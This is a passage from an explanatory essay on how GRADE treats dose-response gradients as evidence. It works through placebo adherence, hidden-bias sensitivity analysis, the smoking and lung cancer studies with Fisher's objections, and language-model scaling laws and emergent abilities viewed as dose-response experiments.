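The placebo row shows the same pattern as the clofibrate row, but slightly more strongly. The clofibrate row alone would have suggested that the drug prevents deaths when people take it. In a trial of aspirin after heart attacks, 5.1% of patients who took their placebo regularly died, compared with 22.0% of those who didn't. This fourfold difference is beyond GRADE's first cut-off for a large effect.

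Patients who take their pills seem to differ from those who don't in ways that affect survival. They may look after themselves better, or patients who become seriously ill may stop taking pills. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* describes a study in which women who took less than 80% of their placebo had twice the rate of hip fractures and 1.67 times the rate of cancer deaths. Another study linked good adherence to fewer road and workplace accidents. It is unlikely that any pill, let alone a placebo, would have all of these effects.

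Adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the Coronary Drug Project had little effect on the differences, and some researchers took this as evidence that adjustment for adherence can't generally work. In *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, Murray and Hernán (2018) argue that researchers can validly adjust for adherence in this trial. They weight patients by how likely people with their medical history were to keep taking the pills. Unlike adjustment for starting characteristics alone, such methods can account for changes in health during a trial. If they are right, the trial's records contained the information needed to remove the false effect. But few observational studies have a placebo group in which researchers could see that their first adjustment had failed.

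Splitting patients at 80% adherence gives only two doses, which is strictly too few for a credible gradient under GRADE's rules. Two analyses that treated adherence as a continuous variable found no relationship with outcomes, though neither examined deaths from all causes.

### When a gradient makes hidden bias less plausible

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum argued in a 2003 article, which Murad and colleagues cite, that a dose-response relationship may or may not make a finding less sensitive to hidden bias, and that researchers can check this in their own data. A study without a gradient can even be less sensitive to hidden bias than a study with one.

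A simple version of the analysis uses matched pairs of people who are alike on every recorded factor, one of them exposed and the other not. Without hidden bias, each member of a pair was equally likely to be the exposed one. A hidden factor can make their odds of exposure differ, and Γ (gamma) is the largest ratio it can create between them. When Γ is 2, one member may have had up to twice the other's odds of being exposed. If the exposure has no effect, the exposed member should do worse in at most Γ/(1 + Γ) of the pairs, which is two thirds when Γ is 2. If the exposed member did worse in a share *s* of the pairs, hidden bias can explain the result only if Γ is at least *s*/(1 − *s*).

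Here are three invented studies. In each, half of the pairs have a low dose and half a high dose.

| Study | Exposed did worse, low dose | Exposed did worse, high dose | Γ needed, all pairs | Γ needed, high-dose pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 75% | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| B | 65% | 65% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| C | 80% | 80% | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If researchers ignore the dose, A and B are equally easy to explain away. The gradient makes A harder to explain away, because a sceptic must also account for the high-dose pairs, which takes a Γ of 3. But C is the most secure of the three, even though it has no gradient.

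These numbers are a simple case of the measure that Rosenbaum (2004) proposed in *Design sensitivity in observational studies* for comparing research strategies by how well they separate real effects from hidden biases. They do not account for chance. In a small study, looking only at the high-dose pairs discards half the data, and the loss of precision can cancel the gain.

The advantage of A can also disappear if hidden bias grows with the dose. In the invented coffee example, a smoker has 2.7 times the odds of a non-smoker of drinking one or two cups rather than none, but 16 times the odds of drinking five or more. A result that takes a Γ of 3 to explain away at the highest dose is not secure when the actual bias there could be 16. The risk of such growing bias depends on what sets the dose. If the local water supply determines how much arsenic people drink, there may be little reason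 for bias to increase at each step. But when people choose their own dose, or their health affects how much they take, we should expect bias to grow with the dose.

Raters will rarely find this calculation already done. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies with Continuous Exposures and Binary Outcomes*, Zhang, Small and Heng (2024) say that such methods are well established for yes-or-no exposures but not for continuous doses. Murad and colleagues think it is unclear whether GRADE's proposal to quantify residual confounding with the E-value can help with gradients.

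### The five checks in GRADE guidance 38

The GRADE Working Group approved its guidance on gradients without dissent in May 2023. Raters first decide whether the gradient is credible, and only then consider rating up.

Murad and colleagues first consider the analysis: the dose-response model should make biological sense, fit the data well and use enough doses. Observational studies of the painkiller rofecoxib found a relative risk of cardiovascular events of 1.33 at up to 25 milligrams a day and 2.19 above that. The difference was statistically significant, but a straight line fits any two points, so these results can't show whether the relationship is linear. Murad and colleagues want at least three doses for a linear model and more for a curve.

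The second check is for confounding. If the studies did not adjust for plausible confounders, or if residual confounding remains a serious concern, raters should not rate up. Murad and colleagues give the example of red meat and heart disease, where there is a gradient, but people who eat a lot of red meat differ from others in so much of their diet that it is hard to tell which part is responsible. These first two checks are the most important, and concerns about either should stop raters from rating up.

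Ecological bias is the error of drawing conclusions about individuals from differences between groups. Suppose that people in three countries eat an average of two, four and six eggs a week, and that 1%, 2% and 3% of them develop heart failure because the populations differ in age. A plot of the three countries shows a perfect gradient, even if people who eat many eggs have the same risk as people in the same country who eat none. One meta-analysis found a gradient between eggs and heart failure across studies, but several of the studies showed no gradient among their own participants. Sometimes researchers can only compare groups. Those studying how the strictness of COVID-19 restrictions related to depression had to compare places, because the restrictions varied little within each one.

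Raters also check whether the gradient has a similar size and shape in different studies. Gradients are similar across studies of physical activity and heart failure, but not across studies of potatoes and type 2 diabetes. No reliable statistical test exists, so raters have to use their judgment. They shouldn't read much into a small study that fails to show a gradient.

The last check is for indirect support, such as a known biological mechanism. Researchers have proposed mechanisms for the gradients between arsenic and lung cancer and between alcohol and bowel cancer. They have no clear biological evidence to explain why people who eat more chocolate, or more sugar, would be less likely to get type 2 diabetes. This check is easy to abuse because a researcher can usually think of a mechanism after seeing the data. Murad and colleagues warn that such explanations can mislead.

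### Why a credible gradient adds only one level

The limit of one level applies even if nobody can name a confounder that might have caused the gradient.

Observational evidence starts at low certainty mainly because of confounding, and Murad and colleagues write that a dose-response gradient does not make confounding less likely. A gradient can still be informative if real effects produce gradients more often than confounders do. Suppose a rater thinks a real effect and confounding are equally likely explanations, and expects a gradient 90% of the time from a real effect and 60% of the time from confounding. Seeing a gradient then raises the probability of a real effect only from 50% to 60%. If good adjustment has removed most confounders that rise with the dose, so that confounding would produce a gradient just 20% of the time, the probability rises to 82%. These percentages are invented,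 but they show why raters need to examine confounding before they give a gradient any weight.

Raters who use ROBINS-I start at high certainty, so for them a credible gradient is a reason to rate down by less. Murad and colleagues allow this only if serious concern about residual confounding was not the reason for rating down. But confounding is one of the main reasons evidence from non-randomized studies usually loses two levels, so under this condition, taken literally, a gradient can rarely affect the rating.

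### What becomes more certain

A credible gradient makes it more certain that the exposure has some effect. It also increases certainty about the size of the effect at doses between those observed. If the RR is 1.6 at the third of five doses and 1.8 at the fourth, a rater can be more confident that the RR at a dose halfway between them is between 1.6 and 1.8. Murad and colleagues admit that this is somewhat circular, because the estimates that gain certainty from the gradient also produced it. Finding the same gradient in other studies reduces the problem.

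A dose-response gradient may not continue outside the observed range of doses. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of radiotherapy after prostate surgery, where each extra gray, the unit of radiation dose, was associated with a 2% increase in survival without relapse. If that means two percentage points and 60% of patients are free of relapse at some dose, a straight line would reach 100% after 20 more gray and then exceed it, which is impossible. Even within the range that doctors use, the gradient didn't settle which dose is best, and the meta-analysis proposed a trial comparing 66 gray with 76.

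A dose-response gradient doesn't make it more certain that the effect is large. Murad and colleagues give the example of air pollution and heart attacks, where the relative risk is 1.01. If a rater's threshold is a doubling of risk, even a very regular gradient doesn't by itself make it more certain that the effect meets that threshold.

Comparing only the highest and lowest doses can hide the fact that a large effect and a gradient come from the same curve. If each daily cup of some drink multiplies a risk by 1.2, the RR for five cups against none is 2.5. A reviewer who reports only that comparison could rate up once for a large effect and once for the gradient, raising the certainty of the evidence from low to high on the basis of one curve. Murad and colleagues warn that comparing extreme categories can produce larger effects than analyzing all the doses. They prefer separate estimates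 for several doses when people have to decide about a particular amount.

### How reviewers have applied the rule

GRADE's earlier guidance on gradients was brief, and reviewers interpreted it differently. A 2022 survey of nutrition research, which Murad and colleagues cite, found 21 eligible reviews with 371 outcomes. The reviewers had rated up 123 of these outcomes, or one in three, for a gradient. Of those 123, 107 had a statistically significant association in a linear dose-response model, though a curved model may have supported some of the other 16.

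For 55% of the outcomes they rated up, the reviewers had already rated the evidence down for at least one other reason. Rating up in those cases goes against GRADE guidance. The gradient offset a fault such as inconsistency or imprecision, and a reader who saw only the final rating would not have known about the fault.

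## Smoking and lung cancer rated by these rules

Hill used smoking and lung cancer as his example of a gradient, and Cornfield and colleagues used their argument about hidden factors to defend the same finding. No trial has randomly assigned people to decades of smoking, so a GRADE rater has to start this evidence at low certainty and then decide how far to rate it up.

### The London hospital patients

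Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Doll and Hill looked for a cause by comparing 709 lung cancer patients in 20 London hospitals with 709 patients who had diseases other than cancer. They matched each cancer patient with a control of the same sex and similar age, usually from the same hospital. Four hospital social workers asked the patients about their smoking. Anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker.

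A case-control study like this can't show what share of smokers get cancer, because the researchers decide how many cancer patients to include. It gives an odds ratio, which is close to the RR when a disease is rare. Among the men with lung cancer, 647 were smokers and 2 were not. Among the male controls, 622 were smokers and 27 were not. The odds ratio is (647 × 27) / (2 × 622), or about 14.

That odds ratio depends heavily on the two men with cancer who were non-smokers. If there had been five, it would have been 5.6. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.3 to 59, so the study alone isn't precise enough for GRADE's second cut-off.

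The amounts smoked are more informative.

| Cigarettes a day (men) | Lung cancer patients | Controls | Odds ratio against non-smokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 1–4 | 33 | 55 | 8 |
| 5–14 | 250 | 293 | 12 |
| 15–24 | 196 | 190 | 14 |
| 25–49 | 136 | 71 | 26 |
| 50 or more | 32 | 13 | 33 |

The gradient remains if we leave out the non-smokers. Men who smoked 50 or more cigarettes a day had 4.1 times the odds of lung cancer of men who smoked one to four.

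Patients with a bad cough might have exaggerated their smoking, but Doll and Hill found that patients with other respiratory diseases didn't report smoking noticeably more than the rest. Interviewer bias was a bigger worry, because the interviewers nearly always knew the diagnosis. However, 209 patients interviewed as lung cancer cases turned out not to have the disease. Only 8% of them smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 25% of the patients who did have lung cancer. If the interviewers' expectations had produced the result, the two groups should have reported similar smoking. Even so, *Cigarettes and Cancer* (1950), the journal's editorial in the same issue, treated faulty memory as the most likely flaw.

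### Fifty years of British doctors

Faulty memory is much less of a problem if researchers ask about smoking first and then record deaths. In 1951, a team sent questionnaires to British doctors, and 34,439 men gave usable replies. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) explains that doctors were likely to describe their habits accurately and were easy to trace through the medical register. The team asked about smoking again five times up to 1991 and followed deaths until 2001. It withdrew about 2,900 men from the study, mostly because they lived abroad, and lost track of only 248 of the others.

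*Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) reports 1,052 deaths from lung cancer. The rates below are standardised for age and calendar year, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Group | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year | RR | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong non-smokers | 16.9 | 1 | |
| Former cigarette smokers | 68.8 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
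| Current, 1–14 a day | 130.6 | 7.7 | 14.9 |
| Current, 15–24 a day | 233.8 | 13.8 | 27.2 |
| Current, 25 or more a day | 415.2 | 24.6 | 48.6 |
| All current cigarette smokers | 249.0 | 14.7 | 29.0 |

Chance is not a plausible explanation for this gradient. The test statistic for the trend was 451, and a value of 3.8 would have been enough for a p-value below 0.05. An American Cancer Society cohort of 187,783 men had similar results. *The Case Against the Cigarette*, Abraham Lilienfeld's article for *The Nation*, reports the cohort's lung cancer death rates as 12.8 per 100,000 for non-smokers and 127.2 for cigarette smokers, a ratio of about 10.

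### Fisher's gene and the inhaling puzzle

Fisher, a geneticist as well as a statistician, accepted that smoking was associated with lung cancer but not that it caused the disease. In a 1957 letter, he described two alternatives: an early stage of the disease might make people want to smoke, or the same genes might influence both smoking and cancer. The first is hard to believe because people usually start smoking decades before any symptoms. The second was a reasonable hypothesis, and Fisher looked for evidence of it.

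If genes influence smoking, identical twins should have more similar habits than fraternal twins. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), Fisher reported that 12 of 51 identical pairs of German men had clearly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 fraternal pairs. Critics replied that identical twins might copy each other. In *Cancer and Smoking* (1958), Fisher answered with British data, mostly on women. Habits differed in 4 of 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth and in 5 of 26 identical pairs brought up together, so copying doesn't seem to explain the similarity.

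But this is evidence for only one of the two links Fisher needed. The twin data contained nothing about lung cancer, and they didn't show how much more common any cancer gene was among smokers.

Fisher's other objection came from the 1950 study. If smoke causes lung cancer, inhaling it should do more harm, but 61.6% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the smokers among the controls. Doll and Hill called this anomalous and accepted it as unexplained. They also noted that the difference disappeared when they compared the cancer patients with all the other patients, allowing for age and sex.

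For *Inhaling* (1959), Fisher obtained the original counts for men, divided by how much they smoked. If inhaling made no difference, about 445 of the cancer patients should have been inhalers, but only 399 were. Fisher asked, with some sarcasm, why researchers who took the smoking association as causal didn't also recommend inhaling as protection against cancer.

Lung cancer's association with inhaling is much weaker than its association with smoking. Pooling Fisher's five groups gives an odds ratio of about 0.74 for inhaling, with an E-value of 2.0, while the E-value for smoking among the doctors is 29. A modest bias could explain the association with inhaling but not the one with smoking, and GRADE would not rate up an odds ratio of 0.74.

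That doesn't fully answer the objection because, as Fisher pointed out, even equal rates would be hard to explain if smoke in the lungs causes cancer. But a yes-or-no answer about inhaling measures dose poorly, especially since heavy smokers inhale less from each cigarette. Poor measurement could hide a harmful effect of inhaling, though it wouldn't normally make inhaling look protective. Although the puzzle justified more research, it was a weak reason to reject a fourteenfold difference.

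### Cornfield's reply

In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues answered the genetic hypothesis by asking how strong the gene would have to be to explain the association. They used a relative risk of about 9 for smokers and, as Marcel Zwahlen recounts in a 2009 commentary, about 60 for heavy smokers.

By the bounding argument, a gene that accounted for the whole RR of 9 would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Even if every smoker had it, at most 11% of non-smokers could have it. If it were 20 times as common among smokers, it would still have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by 15.5. To account for the RR of 60, a gene linked equally strongly to smoking and to lung cancer would have to be about 120 times as common among smokers and multiply the risk by about 120.

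The gradient makes the genetic explanation harder to defend. In the doctors' data, the gene would have to be at least 7.7 times as common among the lightest smokers as among non-smokers, and at least 24.6 times as common among the heaviest.

Cornfield and colleagues wrote that nobody had found or suggested such a factor, which is a weaker claim than that none exists. J. P. Vandenbroucke, in another commentary quoted on Milo Schield's web page about Cornfield, stresses that the argument shows only how difficult it is to think of a likely candidate. But it did mean that a sceptic who named a possible confounder also had to show that it could be strong enough to explain the association. According to Schield, Fisher never replied to the calculation.

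The cohorts might also have started with an unusual mix of healthy and sick people. Cornfield and colleagues argued that if this mix had created the difference in death rates between smokers and non-smokers, the difference should have shrunk over time, but the association grew stronger.

### People who stopped, other cancers and twins

Stopping smoking doesn't change a person's genes, yet among the doctors, former smokers died of lung cancer at 28% of the rate of current smokers. Fisher could have replied that people with the gene find it harder to stop. To explain the difference, the gene would then have to be, say, 6.7 times as common among current smokers as among former smokers and multiply carriers' risk of lung cancer by 6.7. People who stopped younger also gained more years of life. Counting all causes of death, Doll and colleagues estimate a gain of about 3 years for stopping at 60,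 6 at 50, 9 at 40 and 10 at 30.

The rise in lung cancer over time was also difficult to explain genetically, since a population's genes change very little in fifty years. In 1971 the Royal College of Physicians gave this as its chief reason for rejecting the genetic hypothesis. Burch (1977), in *The Biology of Cancer*, objected that recorded deaths rose at much the same time in men and women, although women took up cigarettes about 30 years later. Better diagnosis probably contributed to the rise, but it can't easily explain the difference in rates between doctors who smoked and doctors who didn't, because those rates compare men over the same years.

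Shimonovich and colleagues also suggest checking outcomes that the exposure shouldn't affect. If smokers were more prone to cancer in general, they should have had more of every kind. For 13 cancers with no established link to smoking, Doll and colleagues counted 638 deaths, with yearly rates of 65.9 per 100,000 among non-smokers and 62.6 among current smokers. A general tendency to cancer is therefore an unlikely explanation for the link between smoking and lung cancer, though this check wouldn't rule out a gene that mainly affected the lungs.

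Identical twins who differ in smoking allow a more direct test. If Fisher was right, the twin who smokes should be no more likely to get lung cancer than the twin who doesn't. The 12 pairs with clearly different habits in Fisher's German data were far too few to test this. Even if each pair had included one cigarette smoker with the doctors' death rate, we would expect about one lung cancer death in 33 years. StatsChat (2013), a New Zealand statistics blog, reports that later studies of twins and of measured genotypes found that genetic differences contributed too little to lung cancer to explain its association with smoking.

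### From low to high

A rater first has to state the claim, such as that current cigarette smoking at least doubles a man's risk of dying of lung cancer. The evidence for this claim starts with a rating of low, and none of the five reasons for rating down is serious enough to lower it.

**Risk of bias.** The doctors' death rates are standardised only for age and calendar year, so confounding remains possible. Doll and colleagues think that drinking or a willingness to take risks probably explains most of the smokers' extra deaths from accidents, injury and poisoning. But those deaths were less than 3% of all the smokers' extra deaths, and observational evidence already starts at a low rating to allow for ordinary confounding.

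**Inconsistency** needs more thought because the estimates varied widely. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes the 25 case-control studies and seven cohorts available to the US Surgeon General's committee in 1964. Odds ratios in the case-control studies ranged from 0.8 to 35.4, and mortality ratios in the cohorts ranged from 4.9 to 20.2. Much of this variation has a plausible explanation. For example, *The effect of smoking on lung cancer* puts the British doctors' RR at about 8 after 20 years and above 14 after more than 40, by which time the remaining smokers had smoked for longer. The mortality ratios in all seven cohorts were also well above the threshold of 2.

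**Indirectness.** The researchers studied people who smoked ordinary cigarettes and counted deaths from lung cancer. A rater might be less sure about women, for whom the 1950 odds ratio was only about 2.5.

**Imprecision.** The 1950 study was imprecise, but the later evidence included over a thousand deaths in one cohort.

**Publication bias.** It would have been difficult to suppress enough contrary studies to create such a large effect, and the tobacco industry had a strong incentive to publish them. The American Tobacco Company conducted two studies that found no extra deaths, but the committee dismissed them because they didn't record who smoked and compared tobacco workers with the general population, which tends to be less healthy than people with jobs.

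The doctors' RR of 14.7 and the summary ratio of 10.8 from the seven cohorts are both well above 5, so the size of the effect raises the evidence two levels, from low to high. Even the lightest smokers had an RR of 7.7, so the upgrade doesn't depend on the heaviest smokers.

The gradient is credible and would normally add a level, but there is no level above high. The gradient would matter to a rater who had only the case-control studies. Their summary odds ratio was 5.43, with an interval from 4.82 to 6.11, which includes values just below 5. A cautious rater would therefore add only one level for the large effect, then one for the gradient, and also arrive at high.

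The rating applies to the stated threshold. To turn a true RR of 2 into the observed 14.7, a confounder would need a risk ratio of 14.2 with both smoking and lung cancer. If the true RR were 5, it would need risk ratios of only 5.3. We can therefore be very sure that smoking at least doubles the risk. From the size of the effect alone, we can be somewhat less sure that it multiplies the risk by more than five.

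### Errors that made smoking look safer

Some likely errors would have made the observed effect too small. If 3% of the doctors recorded as lifelong non-smokers had really smoked, and died of lung cancer at the current smokers' rate, the true non-smokers' rate would be 9.7 per 100,000 instead of 16.9, and the RR would be about 26 instead of 14.7. If 10% of the recorded smokers had already stopped and had the former smokers' rate, correcting that error would raise the RR only from 14.7 to 15.9.

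Doll and colleagues also point out that people often stop smoking when they become seriously ill, which moves some of the men most likely to die out of the group of current smokers. The hospital study had a similar bias. Many of its controls had heart or respiratory diseases, which smoking also causes, so they probably smoked more than the general population. The controls in the coffee study, by contrast, may have drunk less coffee than the general population.

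Still, a strict rater wouldn't use GRADE's third reason for rating up here, because some of the remaining confounding, such as smokers having riskier jobs, could make the effect look larger than it is.

### What the rating needed

The independent studies were useful partly because they had different weaknesses. Cancer patients' faulty memories could distort the hospital interviews, but not questionnaires that healthy doctors filled in years earlier. A third of the doctors gave no usable reply in 1951, but no patient in the hospital study refused an interview.

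Researchers could also measure the dose in cigarettes, at least roughly, and ask about it again when habits changed. Without those records, the doctors' study would have shown that smokers had a higher death rate, but not that the rate tripled between the lightest and heaviest smokers. The outcome was death, and the team obtained a cause for 98.9% of the deaths in the cohort. A doctor's opinion of smoking could have influenced the diagnosis much more if the outcome had been vaguer, such as poor lung health.

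The rating also depended on knowing how often non-smokers died of lung cancer. A rate of 249 per 100,000 means that about one smoker in 400 died of the disease each year. Someone who knew only that figure might have thought the risk was small, or blamed the deaths on city air. Comparing it with the non-smokers' rate of 16.9 showed that most of those deaths would probably not have happened without cigarettes.

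## Scaling experiments as dose-response studies

In a scaling experiment, AI developers train a series of models that differ in compute, size or amount of data, and measure how well each one performs. The developers set the dose themselves, whereas Doll and Hill could only ask people how much they had chosen to smoke. Nothing like Fisher's gene could therefore influence both the dose and the result.

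The usual outcome is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 13.5% would have a loss of 2.

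### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. When each model had the best size for its compute *C*, loss fell roughly as

L ∝ C^−0.05

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. This is the log-log shape from GRADE's guidance, and it held across eight orders of magnitude in compute. That is a much wider range of doses than in Doll and Hill's hospital study, where the heaviest smokers smoked perhaps 20 times as much as the lightest.

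That formula can't hold forever, because it lets the loss fall towards zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens of text, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor, the second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite training. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

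L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Those are the dimensions of Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their law. An earlier model, Gopher, used about the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99. Compute is therefore an incomplete measure of the dose, because the loss also depends on how developers divide that compute between model size and data.

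The two laws imply different ways to divide compute between model size and data. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both about 3.2 times.

Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. The models also had different optimisers (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and slightly different ways of splitting text into tokens, so this wasn't a clean comparison. Hoffmann and colleagues ran a fairer test on a smaller scale. They trained two models with 10²¹ operations each, one at the size calculated from their own law and the other at the size calculated from the 2020 law, and kept the models' proportions and training settings the same. The model sized by their own law ended with the lower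 loss.

### Why two experiments disagreed

The best model size grew as C^0.88 in the 2020 results, or C^0.73 after an adjustment, and as about C^0.5 in the 2022 results. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) investigated why they differed by reproducing the older result and then correcting its setup step by step, using more than 900 training runs. These are the results for one of two datasets. R² measures how closely the points follow the fitted line, with 1 as a perfect fit.

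| Setup | Exponent for best model size | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Also matching learning rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size instead of using decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

The first correction was to count the compute used by a model's last layer as part of the dose. Kaplan and colleagues had left it out, which made little difference for large models but understated the compute of the smallest by roughly 90%.

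The other corrections concerned how the models were trained. During warmup, developers gradually raise the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model, and it was so long that small models reached their best amount of training before it ended. They also used the same batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments, which allowed the best small models only a few hundred adjustments.

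These settings handicapped small models much more than large ones, even though keeping them constant looks like good experimental practice. The effect of a constant setting can still vary with the dose. A drug trial would have a similar problem if every patient ate the same diet and that diet made low doses less effective.

It was also hard to guess which setting mattered. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected learning rate decay, the gradual lowering of the learning rate later in training, but matching the decay to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

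The setup with the most errors had the highest R², so a reader who judged the experiment by the regularity of its gradient would have trusted the wrong exponent slightly more than the right one.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call the tuning of such settings the confounding factor in small scaling experiments. They picked settings at random and measured what share of the choices brought a model close to the best loss it could reach. The share was 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters and 28.1% for models with 134 million. A researcher who tries four random choices therefore has about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smallest models and a 73% chance for the larger ones.

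Lourie and colleagues couldn't see a reliable scaling law with only 4 or 16 tuning choices per scale. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. So a small experiment may show no gradient just because nobody tuned the models well enough.

### Corrections and newer formulas

The 2022 formula also had errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of its data points from a published chart and fitted them again. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an interval from 0.454 to 0.455 for one of their exponents. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and they probably had fewer than 500. Their fitting program had stopped too early.

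The corrected values are E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which give a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla. They also imply that developers should use about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the team's two other methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The original formula implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results withstand sizable perturbations of the data, although systematic errors can change them more.

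According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), researchers still mostly use the 2022 formula for pretraining. But because it simply adds the terms for model size and data, it implies that extra data lowers the loss of a small model by exactly as much as that of a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that larger models actually gain more from extra data. They added one exponent, *k*, to allow for this:

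L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When *k* is 1, the new formula is the same as the 2022 formula. With other values of *k*, the benefit of more data depends on model size. On two grids of training runs, the new formula roughly halved the prediction error within the tested range.

Scaling trends also have some theoretical support, the last of GRADE's checks on a gradient. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts how fast loss falls with more data from two properties of the text. One is how quickly the next token becomes less uncertain as the model sees more of the preceding text (γ). The other is how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance (β, unrelated to the β above). The predicted exponent is γ/(2β). It isn't fitted to the loss curve, so the prediction could have failed when the researchers compared it with models trained on a collection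 of simple stories. That makes it more convincing than a mechanism someone proposed after seeing the gradient. However, it covers only the case where data is the limiting factor.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

So far the outcome has been loss, but people who use AI care more about whether it can do a task. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models. If many abilities are like this, a smooth fall in loss is little help in predicting what the next model can do.

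*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that researchers often create the jump by their choice of metric. If the answer to a sum has five digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
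|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong digits falls by one at each step, but the share of correct answers, calculated from the same models' same answers, stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, the weakest model would almost certainly score zero and seem to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with four models from the GPT-3 family. Performance improved smoothly with size when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they kept the strict metric but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there appeared under just two metrics, one that gives credit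 only for an exact match and one that gives credit only for ranking the correct option first.

The number of doses matters too. The largest of the four GPT-3 models had 175 billion parameters and the next largest had 6.7 billion, so even a gradual improvement across that 26-fold gap would look like a jump.

But the metric doesn't explain everything, and Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the argument did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve without a minimum number of layers. That threshold is real, but the task is artificial and doesn't show how common such thresholds are. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, reports that discontinuities can persist under smoother metrics. For example, training the same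 model several times from different random starting points may produce two separate groups of results. If 10% of runs learn a skill at one size, 50% at the next and 90% at the third, the average rises smoothly, but each run either has the skill or doesn't. A developer who trains only one very large model gets just one of those runs.

The metric argument also has a practical limit. When a task needs a completely correct answer, as writing a working computer program often does, the strict metric may be the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues give a reason to expect that researchers could predict the jump by measuring partial success in smaller models, but someone has to make that measurement and check that errors combine in the expected way. If errors are not independent, a model in the table above that gets 60% of digits right could get anywhere from 0% to 60% of its answers completely right.

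### Task scores that do not follow the loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often task scores improve predictably as loss falls. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 (39%) closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, varied too much to predict, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

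Scale can still help on tasks in the other 61%. A task with a sudden rise counts as irregular because a straight line fits it badly, even though larger models do much better on it. So 39% understates how often more compute has an effect, but it is closer to the right figure for how often the next model's score can be predicted.

The same task can also have different gradients in different experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups that had trained models on some of the same text and tested them on the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, one group's scores followed a clean scaling law and the other's changed direction. The groups had used different prompts and numbers of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, while the other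 found one over a wider range. Measuring loss on computer code instead of ordinary web text also reversed which training dataset looked better for one task.

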